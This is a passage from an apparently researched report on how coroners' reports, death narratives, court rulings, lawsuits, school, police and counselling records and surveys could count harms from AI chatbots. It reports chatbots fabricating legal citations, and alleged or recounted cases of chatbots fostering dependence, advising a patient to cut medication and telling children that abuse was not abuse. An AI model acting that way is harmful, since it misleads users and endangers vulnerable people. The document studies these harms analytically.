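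Searching reports for a chatbot's name is easier than identifying which reports concern a child's suicide. The judiciary has published the full text of each report on a web page since January 2023, so the searchable text covers almost the whole period in which a report could mention ChatGPT. In its *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, the judiciary announced that it would stop assigning categories because users can now search for specific words. Carter dates this change to April 2026. A researcher using word search no longer depends on a clerk having put a death in the right category, and doesn't need a language model made by the company whose product is in question.

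Redactions and slow publication also limit what researchers can find. Before publishing a report, the Chief Coroner's office removes details of how the person died, along with some private information. For example, the published report on a death linked to a web forum has the forum's name blacked out. If officials blacked out a chatbot's name, a keyword search for it would miss the report even though the coroner had named it. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* says that coroners now submit a report for publication only after the 56 days for a reply have passed, and that the Chief Coroner may decide not to publish it. In that case, a short notice appears instead, and a researcher can ask the local coroner for a copy.

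### Obtaining conversations under section 101

The report with the missing forum name concerns Leo Barber, who was 16 when he died in November 2023. Gritt (2025), in *Leo Barber*, found that posts on the forum had probably reinforced the boy's decision to end his life and so had contributed to his death. The case shows how hard it can be for a coroner to find out what a child did online, although no chatbot was involved.

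Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives coroners a way to obtain such evidence. According to Carter, coroners have been able since April 2024 to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, of an investigation into a child's death. Ofcom must then order the online service to hand over information. This can include what the child saw and wrote, how they came to see the content and how they responded to it. Since September 2025, Ofcom has also had to order the service to preserve the data so that it is not lost during the investigation.

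Gritt used this procedure to ask for Barber's Google data and received nothing. As he understood it, Google's position was that the data belonged to Google LLC, an American company outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and that US law prohibited it from complying. The police could examine Barber's online activity only because his parents had what they believed to be his usernames and passwords. Without these, Gritt wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". He considered the lack of access itself a danger to other people, since inquests help to prevent deaths, so he reported it to Google.

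OpenAI is also an American company and could raise the same objection. The procedure covers only services that the Act regulates, which may not include every chatbot, and it applies only when a child has died. For now, a coroner is more likely to see a chatbot conversation if the police can unlock the phone. The phone is also the more independent source, because the company has no part in choosing what to disclose.

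Inquests are also slow. Walker's came almost 11 months after his death, and Barber's ended after nearly 22 months. A rise in chatbot use among people who died in 2026 might not appear in prevention reports until 2028.

### Death investigations in the United States

The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System covers every suicide in most of the United States. It collects death certificates and investigation reports, which trained staff in each state use to write two short narratives about each death, one based on the police report and the other on the report of the coroner or medical examiner. Only 17 states supplied data on suicides in 2013, but 47 did by 2020, counting Washington, DC. Unlike the English reports, the system includes suicides whether or not an official saw a wider danger, so a researcher could calculate the share of suicides whose narratives mention a chatbot.

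No published study appears to have done so yet. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It looked for any mention of online activity in narratives about the suicides of 29,124 people aged 10 to 24 between 2013 and 2022. The data end a month after ChatGPT's launch.

The team began by searching for 51 words and phrases, such as "social media" and "computer". This search found an estimated 97% of the narratives that mentioned online activity, and about 80% of the narratives it returned were relevant. The team then used a small, openly available language model to read the narratives more closely. The model recognised only 52% of the references to online activity when given a whole narrative, which averages 19 sentences, but 94.5% when given one sentence at a time. A more recent model might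 do better with whole narratives, but the result suggests that a model asked whether a chatbot appears in a long document could miss it.

The researchers also corrected their totals for the model's errors by multiplying the share it flagged by its precision and dividing by its recall. The model flagged 3.55% of the young people as victims of harm online, with a precision of 72.0% and a recall of 62.1%, so the corrected share is 3.55% × 0.720 ÷ 0.621, or about 4.1%. The same correction would work for chatbots if someone first measured the precision and recall of a search for them. The correction cannot add anything that the investigators did not find.

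The narratives seem to leave out much of the young people's online activity. The model found online activity in 9,194 narratives, just under a third, although more than 97% of young Americans use the internet every day. Only 10.7% of those 9,194 narratives, or about 3% of all the deaths, drew on a search of the person's devices. Most of the rest relied on what relatives and friends said.

Relatives may know less about a person's conversations with a chatbot than about an argument on Instagram, because nobody else took part in them. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman who confided in the chatbot and nobody else before her death. The police investigating Walker's death would have learned nothing about ChatGPT if they had only interviewed his parents. A search of the American narratives would probably find far fewer chatbot cases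 than investigators could have found by looking at phones.

Changes in police practice can also create false trends. In 2020, officers avoided entering homes because of COVID-19 and examined fewer devices. Mentions of some online activities, such as conflicts and victimisation, also fell. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues think the missing searches may explain part of the drop. If police forces started checking every phone for chatbot conversations, mentions of them would rise even if chatbot use had not.

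Access to the narratives is restricted, and the team's data agreement allowed only open language models running on approved university computers. This kept the data away from commercial chatbots and prevented any company from changing the model halfway through the study.

The main drawback is the delay between deaths and published studies. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide*, which tested language models on the same narratives, used deaths from 2020 and 2021 and came out in March 2026. The study of online activity came out about two and a half years after the last death it covered. At those speeds, the first studies to cover all of 2025 would appear between the middle of 2028 and early 2030.

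### Court rulings on invented cases

Courts record citations of cases made up by chatbots far more often than hospitals or coroners record any kind of AI error. Both lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents containing these made-up cases, known as hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with them, which had 2,184 cases by October 2026. By comparison, the Danish and Vanderbilt searches together found 66 patients.

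Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. It excludes cases in which one side merely accuses the other, fake citations with no link to AI, and uses of AI in court that produced no hallucination. Charlotin makes an exception for some rulings in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call.

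The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Other early entries are less clear-cut:

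| Case (all from 2023) | What the entry records | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| *Nash*, Western Australia | Cited authorities that did not exist | The court said only that "perhaps" an AI program had helped |
| *Scott*, Maine | Two invented cases | No one identified the AI tool |
| Unnamed case, Manchester | Invented citations | The source is a news item, and there may have been no formal decision |
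| An election case in Brazil | A lawyer filed a "fable" written with ChatGPT | The lawyer openly presented it as ChatGPT's work, so it may have deceived nobody |

The Australian judges wrote "Chat GPT" with a space, so a search of rulings for "ChatGPT" would have missed the sentence. Charlotin's database avoids this problem because a person reads each ruling, but other people might have set different rules for which rulings to include.

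#### How fast the count is growing

In July 2025, MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases and quoted Charlotin as saying that new ones were "popping up every day". The database's stated total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill checked the database on 12 October and found 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

| Date of count | Cases | Average added per day since the previous count |
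|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The count has grown more than tenfold in 15 months, but the last column reflects when cases entered the database rather than when courts decided them. Charlotin invites readers to send in cases he lacks, and more will do so as the database becomes better known. Judges have also become more suspicious. Some of the growth would have happened even if lawyers had used AI no more often and no more carelessly than before.

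The count cannot give an error rate without the total number of court filings that used AI. It is also hard to tell whether better AI has reduced the problem for each user. If a model invents cases half as often but three times as many lawyers use it, the number of rulings will still rise.

#### Why courts notice

The harm here is mostly lost time and money, along with damage to clients' cases. It is much easier to detect than a worsening delusion, but that has little to do with how common either harm is.

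Anyone with access to a legal library can check whether a citation is real, whereas in the psychiatric searches two trained readers could disagree about whether a note described harm at all. Opposing lawyers also have a motive to check, as in *Mata*, where the airline's lawyers gained by exposing the false cases. Nobody on a hospital ward has a similar motive to find out whether a patient's chatbot agreed with him.

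Most of the steps at which cases are lost from health records don't arise in court. A judge sees the faulty document directly, whereas a nurse learns of a patient's conversation with an AI only if the patient mentions it. The judge may then have to explain the matter in a ruling, since imposing a fine or dismissing a claim requires reasons, and courts publish many of their rulings.

Even so, the count is a minimum. A judge who finds an invented case may ignore it and decide the claim on other grounds, or tell the lawyer off in person and write nothing. An overworked court may not check citations when neither side has a lawyer. Lawsuits that settle early leave no ruling. In the article that MPR News published, Charlotin told the US broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

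The database probably also captures a larger share of crude errors than of subtle ones. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases and seven real or supposed cases whose content the lawyers had misrepresented. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it was misrepresented. Among errors made with specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, a larger share may be subtle. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which such tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. If lawyers move from general chatbots to these tools, the number of rulings could fall even while many errors continue.

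Automated checking could raise or lower the count, depending on whether courts or lawyers used it more. Charlotin has built a checker that looks for hallucinated references. Courts that adopted such software would find errors that judges now miss, but lawyers who ran it before filing would remove the errors before a judge saw them.

### Lawsuits over injuries from chatbots

People who believe that a chatbot injured them or killed a relative can also sue, and their claims contain details that hospital notes don't. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. PolitiFact read portions of the transcripts that his family had supplied. In one, he called the chatbot his only friend, and it replied as if it knew a side of him that his brother had never seen.

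Transcripts like these could fill the largest gap in the psychiatric searches, where the notes were too brief to show that a chatbot had helped develop a patient's ideas. A transcript shows whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea and how the other responded. Transcripts also come from the user's own account, so the family can read or publish them without the company's permission.

A complaint is still one side's argument. Lawyers choose which exchanges to quote, and they have no reason to include the ones in which the chatbot urged the user to see a doctor. The Raine complaint also makes claims that a transcript can't prove. It alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace the boy's ties to his family and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. The first claim is an interpretation of the conversations.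 OpenAI's internal documents could confirm or refute the second, but the family's lawyers would have to obtain them through the court.

News coverage tends to blur the difference between an allegation and a finding. In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Dupré (2026) reports a lawsuit by the family of a woman who had been taking epilepsy medicine. The headline states the family's central allegation as fact. In *Tell Everyone*, however, Cole (2026) writes that Austin Gordon, who died at 40, "allegedly" became emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. A researcher who counted both cases from their headlines would be counting claims of unequal certainty, neither yet supported by a court's finding.

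The epilepsy case is still useful because a single well-documented allegation can show researchers what to look for, even though many allegations can't show how often a harm happens. The case concerns physical harm from medical advice, which a search of psychiatric notes would almost certainly miss, so it suggests that researchers should search neurology and emergency records too.

Counting lawsuits through news reports can also count the same case more than once. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 news articles about alleged psychiatric harm from chatbots and found that they described 36 separate cases, so counting articles would have nearly doubled the total. The review also recorded the type of evidence each article offered and how strongly it attributed the harm to the chatbot, so later readers can distinguish a family's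 transcript from a reporter's summary.

Many families never sue. The parents of the young woman who confided only in ChatGPT decided against it, and her mother, a journalist named Reiley, has campaigned for changes in the industry instead. Other families may never find the conversations, or may be unable to face a trial or find a lawyer. A lawyer who is paid only on winning has good reason to prefer cases with a death, a complete transcript and a sympathetic victim. Someone who lost a job after weeks of losing sleep to conversations with a chatbot, and who deleted them out of embarrassment, is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit.

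Charlotin counts an accusation of invented citations only once a court has accepted it. The same rule applied to injuries would exclude the Raine, Gordon and epilepsy cases while they rest on complaints alone. The list would be far smaller and more reliable, and perhaps almost empty for some years. A researcher who wants early warning could keep separate lists of allegations and findings, and move a case to the second when a judge or jury rules on it.

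If an AI company pays a family to end a lawsuit, the court makes no finding on what the chatbot did, and the agreement may keep both sides from discussing it. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the lawsuits that reach a verdict may be weaker than average. A run of verdicts in favour of AI companies would therefore not be good evidence that their products are safe.

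## School and social work records

Teachers and social workers see children week by week, so they could notice harm sooner than coroners and courts, which usually learn of a harmful conversation after someone has died or sued. But no published study appears to have searched school or social work records for harm from AI, the way the Danish and Vanderbilt teams searched psychiatric notes. Journalists and charities have obtained some counts, mostly in the UK, and a few researchers have tested software on child protection notes.

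These are the main records in England:

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarding log** | Staff concerns about a pupil's welfare | The school | School staff |
| **Misconduct file** | Alleged cheating or bad behaviour | The school or university | Its own staff, though outsiders can ask for totals |
| **Exclusion code** | Set reasons for sending a pupil home | The school, which reports it to the government | Anyone can see totals, but there is no text to search |
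| **Child protection case notes** | Visits, phone calls and decisions | The council | Council staff and approved researchers |
| **Safeguarding review** | Lessons from a child's death or serious injury | The local safeguarding partnership | Anyone, if the partnership publishes it |

No exclusion code is specific to AI. A school that excluded a boy for making a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image) of a classmate could record the reason as misuse of online technology, sexual misconduct or bullying.

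Staff use safeguarding logs to record concerns that a child may be at risk, but most of the available counts from education come from misconduct files, which staff open when a student may have broken a rule. These counts therefore measure cheating with AI, not harm to the student. For example, a misconduct file won't show how little a student may have learned by having a chatbot write every essay.

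### Misconduct counts from universities

Freedom of information law lets anyone ask a UK public body for information it holds. The Guardian used it to ask 155 universities about cheating with AI, and 131 answered. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) gives the result as 5.1 confirmed cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before.

NDTV doesn't report how many universities kept no separate category for AI, but many of those that answered probably had no figure to give. Although 85% of the universities answered, 7,000 cases at 5.1 per 1,000 students implies a student population of about 1.4 million, a little under half the UK total.

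Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reports a similar request to the 24 universities of the Russell Group, a set of large research universities. At least six could not supply a count. Southampton, Birmingham, Exeter and Imperial did not identify cases involving AI, while Cardiff and Warwick left misconduct to individual departments or schools and said that collating the data would take too much work. Others gave these figures:

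| University | Suspected cases, 2022–23 | Suspected cases, 2023–24 | Penalties, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 36 | 130 | 78, with more cases pending |
| Sheffield | 6 | 92 | 79 |
| Queen Mary, London | 10 | 89 | 89 |
| LSE | Fewer than 5 | 20 | No data yet |
| Queen's, Belfast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for Belfast means only that staff reported no suspicions of chatbot misuse in two years. At least one student there very likely misused a chatbot in that time.

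A university may hold records of academic misconduct involving AI but have no easy way to count the cases. *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct* (2025) explains that the University of East Anglia has no sub-category for AI, so someone would have to read each file. The university had 453 files on suspected plagiarism and collusion for 2023–24 alone. Reading them at 10 minutes each would take 75.5 hours, and the law lets a university refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours.

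Eighteen hours would be enough to read 108 files. If a fifth of a random sample that size involved AI, the true share would probably be within about 7 percentage points of that. Journalists who get this kind of refusal could therefore ask for a random sample instead.

The national figures also suggest that some students have changed how they cheat. Recorded cases of traditional plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24. Adding that year's 5.1 AI cases gives 20.3, only slightly more than before ChatGPT. Early figures for the following year pointed to 8.5 plagiarism cases and 7.5 AI cases per 1,000, a total of 16. Anyone who looked only at AI cases would see a steep rise in misconduct that the total doesn't show.

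Most cheating with AI probably escapes notice. NDTV cites a test at the University of Reading in which 94% of AI-written submissions went undetected. If every university missed that share, 5.1 confirmed cases per 1,000 would correspond to about 85 actual cases (5.1 ÷ 0.06). The same article mentions a survey in which 88% of students said they used AI for assessments, but that figure includes uses their universities allow.

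### False accusations from detection software

Some accusations that a student used AI rest on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, told The Guardian that AI use is "near impossible to prove" whatever percentage a detector gives, because there is no copied original to compare the essay with.

Even a small error rate could produce many false accusations. If a university with 20,000 students checked 100,000 honest essays a year, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of such essays would flag 1,000 of them. At the national rate of 5.1 per 1,000 students, a university of that size would have only 102 confirmed cases a year.

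When an AI detector wrongly flags work as AI-written, AI has harmed a student who may never have used it, and that student appears in the misconduct file as the suspect. A researcher could look for such cases among accusations that began with a detector score and ended without a penalty. At Sheffield, 13 of the 92 suspected cases in 2023–24 led to no penalty. Some of those students may have been innocent, and staff may have lacked proof against others.

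Universities are moving away from this software, which will change the counts again. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes the trend in the United States. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with Turnitin, which sells a plagiarism checker and an AI detector. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of misconduct. An admission is better evidence than a detector score if the student makes it freely. But Wonkhe also found fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect, and an anxious student may confess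 to end the process.

### Sexual deepfakes of pupils

Deepfakes are a better test of school records than cheating is, because a pupil whose classmates circulate a fake nude image of her has plainly suffered harm. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports a survey in which two in five head teachers had dealt with pupils' images being misused, manipulated or used for blackmail. That category includes cases that didn't involve AI, and the figure comes from heads' answers rather than their schools' logs.

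Police records are easier to ask about. In 2025 at least four English forces received the same request for offences that involved intimate images or sexual images of children and had notes containing "AI", "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" or "deepfake". Dorset Police (2025) found 45, of which 35 involved images of children. West Midlands Police (2025), which serves more than three times as many people, found four, none of them under the child-image laws. Greater Manchester Police (2025) found none. North Yorkshire Police referred the requester to an earlier answer and warned against comparing forces, because they record data differently.

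The three forces that searched used keywords rather than an AI flag, and small differences in how they searched could explain much of the gap. Dorset searched log entries as well as summaries of each offence, which gave the words more chances to appear. Greater Manchester's first search matched "ai" inside words like "rail", so the force added a space on either side of the term. That excludes "rail" but also misses "AI-generated" and any "AI" followed by a full stop. The requester had suggested a better option, searching for "ai" as a whole word regardless of punctuation.

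The first description of an offence may not mention AI. South Yorkshire Police recorded 1,187 offences involving indecent images of children in 2023–24. They searched only the initial description of each offence and found "Snapchat" in 152 and "AI" in none. A victim can tell an officer which app was used to share an image, but the officer may need a specialist to determine whether AI was used to make it.

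A separate request to Police Scotland (2025) covered suspects under 18, which would have come closer to counting incidents between pupils. The force found 105 incidents by keyword search, but it doesn't normally record a suspect's age at that stage and could not search the full text of its crime reports. None of these replies shows how many victims were pupils.

National figures do not fill the gap. In January 2026 a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government did not centrally hold information on whether intimate-image offences involved deepfakes (Jones, 2026, *Intimate Image Abuse*). Cleveland Police (2026) had no crime type for deepfakes of adults until 6 February 2026, so counts from before and after that date won't be comparable.

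In August 2024 South Korea's education ministry wrote to all 17 regional education offices to ask schools about deepfakes. The offices had received reports of 196 victims since January, of whom 186 were students and 10 were teachers. Asia Business Daily's *196 Cases of School 'Deepfake' Damage Reported* adds that the Korea Women's Human Rights Institute had already identified 288 teenage victims that year.

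The ministry's second survey, ten days after the first, added 421 victims and brought the total to 617, and by October the count of students alone had reached 814, according to Asia Business Daily. The total probably more than tripled in those ten days because people came forward, since a surge of new images on that scale is unlikely.

A teachers' union announced 517 victims after its own survey, but only 29 had confirmed that someone had made a fake image from their photos. The other 488 had received threats or heard of them indirectly, as Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures* reports. Sixteen of the 29 were teachers, more than the ministry had found in the whole country, so some teachers evidently told their union but not their education office.

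The suspects are often children too. South Korean police had detained 387 people over deepfakes that year, more than 80% of them teenagers, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. One incident can therefore produce both a safeguarding entry for the girl in the image and a discipline file for the boy who made it, and a researcher who adds the two together counts the incident twice. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a commentary for youth justice lawyers, warns that a child suspect may also have been coerced.

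British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 397 in all of 2025 and notes that the fakes include images edited without AI. These reports don't depend on a teacher or police officer recording the incident, but the child has to know that the image and the service exist.

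### Childline counsellors' notes

The closest parallel to the psychiatric searches comes from Childline, a British helpline for children. Its counsellors, who are not teachers or social workers, write notes on what children tell them. The NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, searches those notes for keywords and explains its method in *The government must be tougher on social media platforms*.

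*Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin) reports that AI, chatbots or related terms came up in 367 counselling sessions between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. Just over half (191) concerned wellbeing, which includes self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Children described using AI to rate their bodies, "diagnose" eating disorders and plan long fasts. Some said a chatbot had discouraged them from telling a safe adult about abuse, or had told them that what happened to them was not abuse.

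If a chatbot persuades a child that her experience isn't abuse, her case may never reach social workers, because she may not tell anyone who would open a file.

The 367 sessions mentioned AI, but the NSPCC has not published how many described harm. It notes that its searches for social media platforms also return neutral and positive experiences. To get a figure comparable to the 38 Danish patients, someone would have to read all 367 notes and judge whether each describes harm. That is only about twice as many notes as the Danish team read.

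Records can also mention a chatbot because it acted well. Casey (2026) reports in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* that an Irish text service for young people has seen more users arrive through chatbot referrals. These users are more distressed, and staff need longer to calm them. If a counsellor notes that a chatbot referred a teenager, the record will mention AI even though the chatbot may have made that teenager safer.

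### Child protection case notes

Social workers write a great deal about each family. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested a language model on 100 child welfare cases, which had 6,031 regular case notes, or about 60 per case. The model had to judge whether a note showed progress on a planned activity, which requires interpretation, as judging harm does. To check the model's answers, the paper's first author read all the notes and took ambiguous ones to two colleagues who worked at the agency.

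Software can already find some harms in such notes. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) used investigation narratives from the American Midwest that earlier screening had linked to substance problems. A locally run model searched them for seven types of substance, and experts checked 900 cases. Precision was 92% to 100% for the categories reported in the abstract. Earlier studies used language models to detect domestic violence and firearms in similar narratives.

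The substance study did not judge how a drug had affected the family. The equivalent here would be judging whether a chatbot had harmed a child. A council could run such a model on its own computers, subject to privacy law.

### Published safeguarding reviews

Safeguarding reviews are the easiest social work records for an outsider to read. No published review appears to name a chatbot, though nobody seems to have searched them all.

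The rules for starting a review may explain part of this. According to Islington SCP, a London safeguarding partnership, a council in England must notify a national panel when a child dies or suffers serious harm and the council knows or suspects abuse or neglect. That duty does not apply if a teenager dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot and nobody suspects abuse or neglect. The numbers are also small, with serious incidents affecting 485 children in the year to March 2024, according to the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *'Mission-led' government must centre vulnerable children*.

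A researcher could begin with suicides. On 23 July 2026, the panel published a briefing on adolescents who had died by suicide, according to a safeguarding partnership in Berkshire (BWSCP, 2026). The reviews it drew on would be few enough to read in full.

A keyword search for "AI" would need some care, because safeguarding partnerships replace children's names with letters. In 2026 North Yorkshire's partnership published a briefing about "Child AI", *Safeguarding Practice Review* (NYSCP, 2026). The letters apparently follow a sequence, since NYSCP (2026) also published a briefing about "Child AJ". Even a search for "AI" as a whole word, in capitals, would match the first briefing, probably many times.

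## Harm that never reaches a record

Even a well-designed search of safeguarding reviews cannot find a teenager whose chatbot conversations no adult knew about. Hospital notes, inquests and court rulings have the same limit. To judge how much harm these records miss, researchers need evidence about people no professional has written about. Some of this evidence has come from a support group's website, surveys of patients and clinicians, and OpenAI.

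### Accounts sent to a support group

The Human Line Project supports people who believe that an AI chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it collected accounts through a form on its website, removed identifying details and passed the accounts to Hamilton Morrin's team at King's College London. The team discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, and analysed the remaining 185 in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. The affected people wrote 95 of these, and other people, mostly relatives and partners, wrote the other 90.

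Only 55 accounts (29.7%) mentioned that the person had seen a health professional, and 39 (21.1%) mentioned a hospital admission. If the same shares applied to everyone harmed by chatbots, even a perfect search of all health records would miss about seven in ten of them.

Probably more than 29.7% of these people had seen a professional. The form for relatives and friends listed "hospitalization" among 14 types of harm to tick, but didn't ask about seeing a doctor or therapist. A woman describing how her husband lost his job might not think to mention his doctor. Leaving out a question seems to have lowered another figure in the study. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis came up in 54.7% of the first-hand accounts but in only 8.9% of the second-hand ones, where the form didn't ask about it. The true rates in the two groups are unlikely to differ sixfold.

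The number of hospital admissions also looks high compared with the number of people who saw a professional. If everyone admitted was also counted as having seen a professional, 39 of those 55 people (71%) were admitted. Far more people see a family doctor or therapist than enter a psychiatric ward, so respondents probably left out many of the less dramatic visits.

Among all harmed people, though, the share who see a professional could be well below 29.7%. Someone whose partner ended up in hospital has more reason to look for a support group than someone who lost a few weeks' sleep, so the 185 accounts probably describe unusually severe harm. The share could also be higher than 29.7%, if people who got good help from a doctor felt no need to contact the group. The figure is therefore not a population rate, or a firm upper limit on what a search of health records could find.

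Two clinicians rated each account, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed fairly well on whether the person had seen a professional (kappa 0.77) and whether they had been admitted (0.74). They agreed less on delusions (0.52), probably because it's often unclear from a short account how firmly the person held a belief. They agreed even less on whether this was the person's first mental illness (0.35).

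Some of these people may appear in records outside health care. The accounts include 31 lost jobs, 11 divorces, 9 arrests and 5 parents who lost custody of a child. A police or family court file could exist for someone who never saw a doctor, although it might not name the chatbot.

The study has ties to OpenAI and to the Human Line Project, a group that exists because of the harms it reports. Morrin and a colleague declared OpenAI funding for unrelated research, and the Human Line Project's chief executive is a co-author. The King's researchers did the rating without the group's involvement.

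### Whether patients tell their doctors

A harmed person who sees a professional still has to mention the chatbot for the record to include it. Phreesia's *How AI chatbots are rapidly reshaping patients’ health behaviors* reports an April 2026 survey of 3,322 US adults who had just checked in for a medical appointment using software that Phreesia sells. Of those surveyed, 21% used chatbots for health information, and 48% of those users did not discuss the chatbot's answers with their doctor. That is about one in ten of all the patients surveyed, not the "one in 2 patients" stated in the report's summary.

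Three smaller surveys found that an even larger share of people did not disclose their AI use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked young people about seeking mental health advice from chatbots. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed Polish adults recruited mostly through Instagram. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* includes a group of Belgian psychology students.

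| Survey | Who answered the question | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phreesia | About 700 US patients who used chatbots for health information | 48% did not discuss it with their doctor | Most questions to the chatbot were about physical or general health |
| McBain and colleagues | 184 Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 63.3% had told nobody | Many had not recently talked to a doctor |
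| Wójcik and colleagues | 519 Polish adults who had used AI before a medical visit | 82.5% had not told a doctor | The visit may never have taken place |
| *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* | 42 students who had used chatbots for mental health and had been in treatment | 83.3% had not told their therapist | Half had finished treatment, perhaps before they used a chatbot |

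None of these percentages measures the share of patients seeing a clinician who have not disclosed their chatbot use. The Belgian figure can be adjusted to come closer. Of the 42 students, 35 had not told their therapist, and 21 were no longer in treatment. Even if all 21 who had left treatment were among those 35, at least 14 of the 21 still in treatment, or 67%, had not told their therapist.

In the American survey, 16.4% of users had told a trusted adult about the chatbot, a group that included parents, teachers and doctors, so at most 16.4% had told a doctor. About 30% of users had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. These users were no more likely than the rest to have told anyone about the chatbot (odds ratio 1.01), although with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.35. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace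 and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on psychiatric patients' use of chatbots, concludes that some of the young people who told nobody had probably had an appointment where they could have mentioned it.

The Polish survey suggests why people say nothing. Among 235 people who had not told a doctor, and who had never skipped a visit on a chatbot's advice, 86% feared a bad reaction and 75% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority. Patients with those worries may answer a doctor's neutral question about AI use even though they would never raise the subject, but clinicians rarely ask. Kahlon and colleagues note that questions about AI use are not yet standard in first psychiatric assessments, and clinicians writing for the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) have noticed that patients seldom bring it up unprompted. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National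 Institute of Mental Health, says in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) that asking can also bring out other things a patient would not have volunteered.

All four surveys mostly cover ordinary use, and patients harmed by a chatbot may behave differently. Of the patients who told Phreesia that they took a chatbot's information to their doctor, two-thirds did so to check it. A patient who fully believes the chatbot has less reason to check. But a man with a delusion may cite ChatGPT as proof that he is right, as the man in the report's first example did, or his sister may tell the nurse about the chatbot.

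This difference greatly changes any estimate of the total. In the invented example, where 60 counted cases implied 1,000 harms, half of patients were assumed to mention the chatbot. If only 17.5% do, as in the Polish survey, the same 60 cases imply about 2,900 harms.

### What clinicians report

Surveys of clinicians can include cases that a clinician remembers but never wrote down. The largest so far is the American Psychological Association's, from April 2026. Its press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 1,242 licensed psychologists completed the survey, a response rate of 6.3%. The release also reports that more than 22,000 were invited, which would make the rate 5.6%. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) puts the number invited at more than 19,700, which fits the 6.3%.

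More than three-quarters of the psychologists said their patients talked about AI in therapy. The two results closest to harm cover only the psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, not all 1,242. Of this group, 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients who were developing "distorted thinking or delusions". Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes these ongoing conversations as use for therapy or companionship.

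Even if that group included every psychologist whose patients had talked about AI (77% of respondents), the 15% would be about 143 people, or 12% of respondents. Psychologists who had seen a worrying case may also have been more willing to reply. If none of the invited psychologists who didn't reply had seen such a patient, the share among everyone invited would be below 1%.

The share of psychologists who report such patients is also a poor guide to the share of patients affected. Suppose each psychologist treats 100 people, and 12 in every 100 psychologists have one patient with chatbot-related delusions. That is 12 patients in 10,000. If each of those 12 psychologists had five such patients, it would be 60 in 10,000, but the survey result would still be 12%.

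The wording is also broader than it looks, because psychologists use "distorted thinking" for everyday habits such as always expecting the worst, which are far from psychosis. *Scientific American* summarized the result as "delusional thinking", which sounds more serious than the wording of the question.

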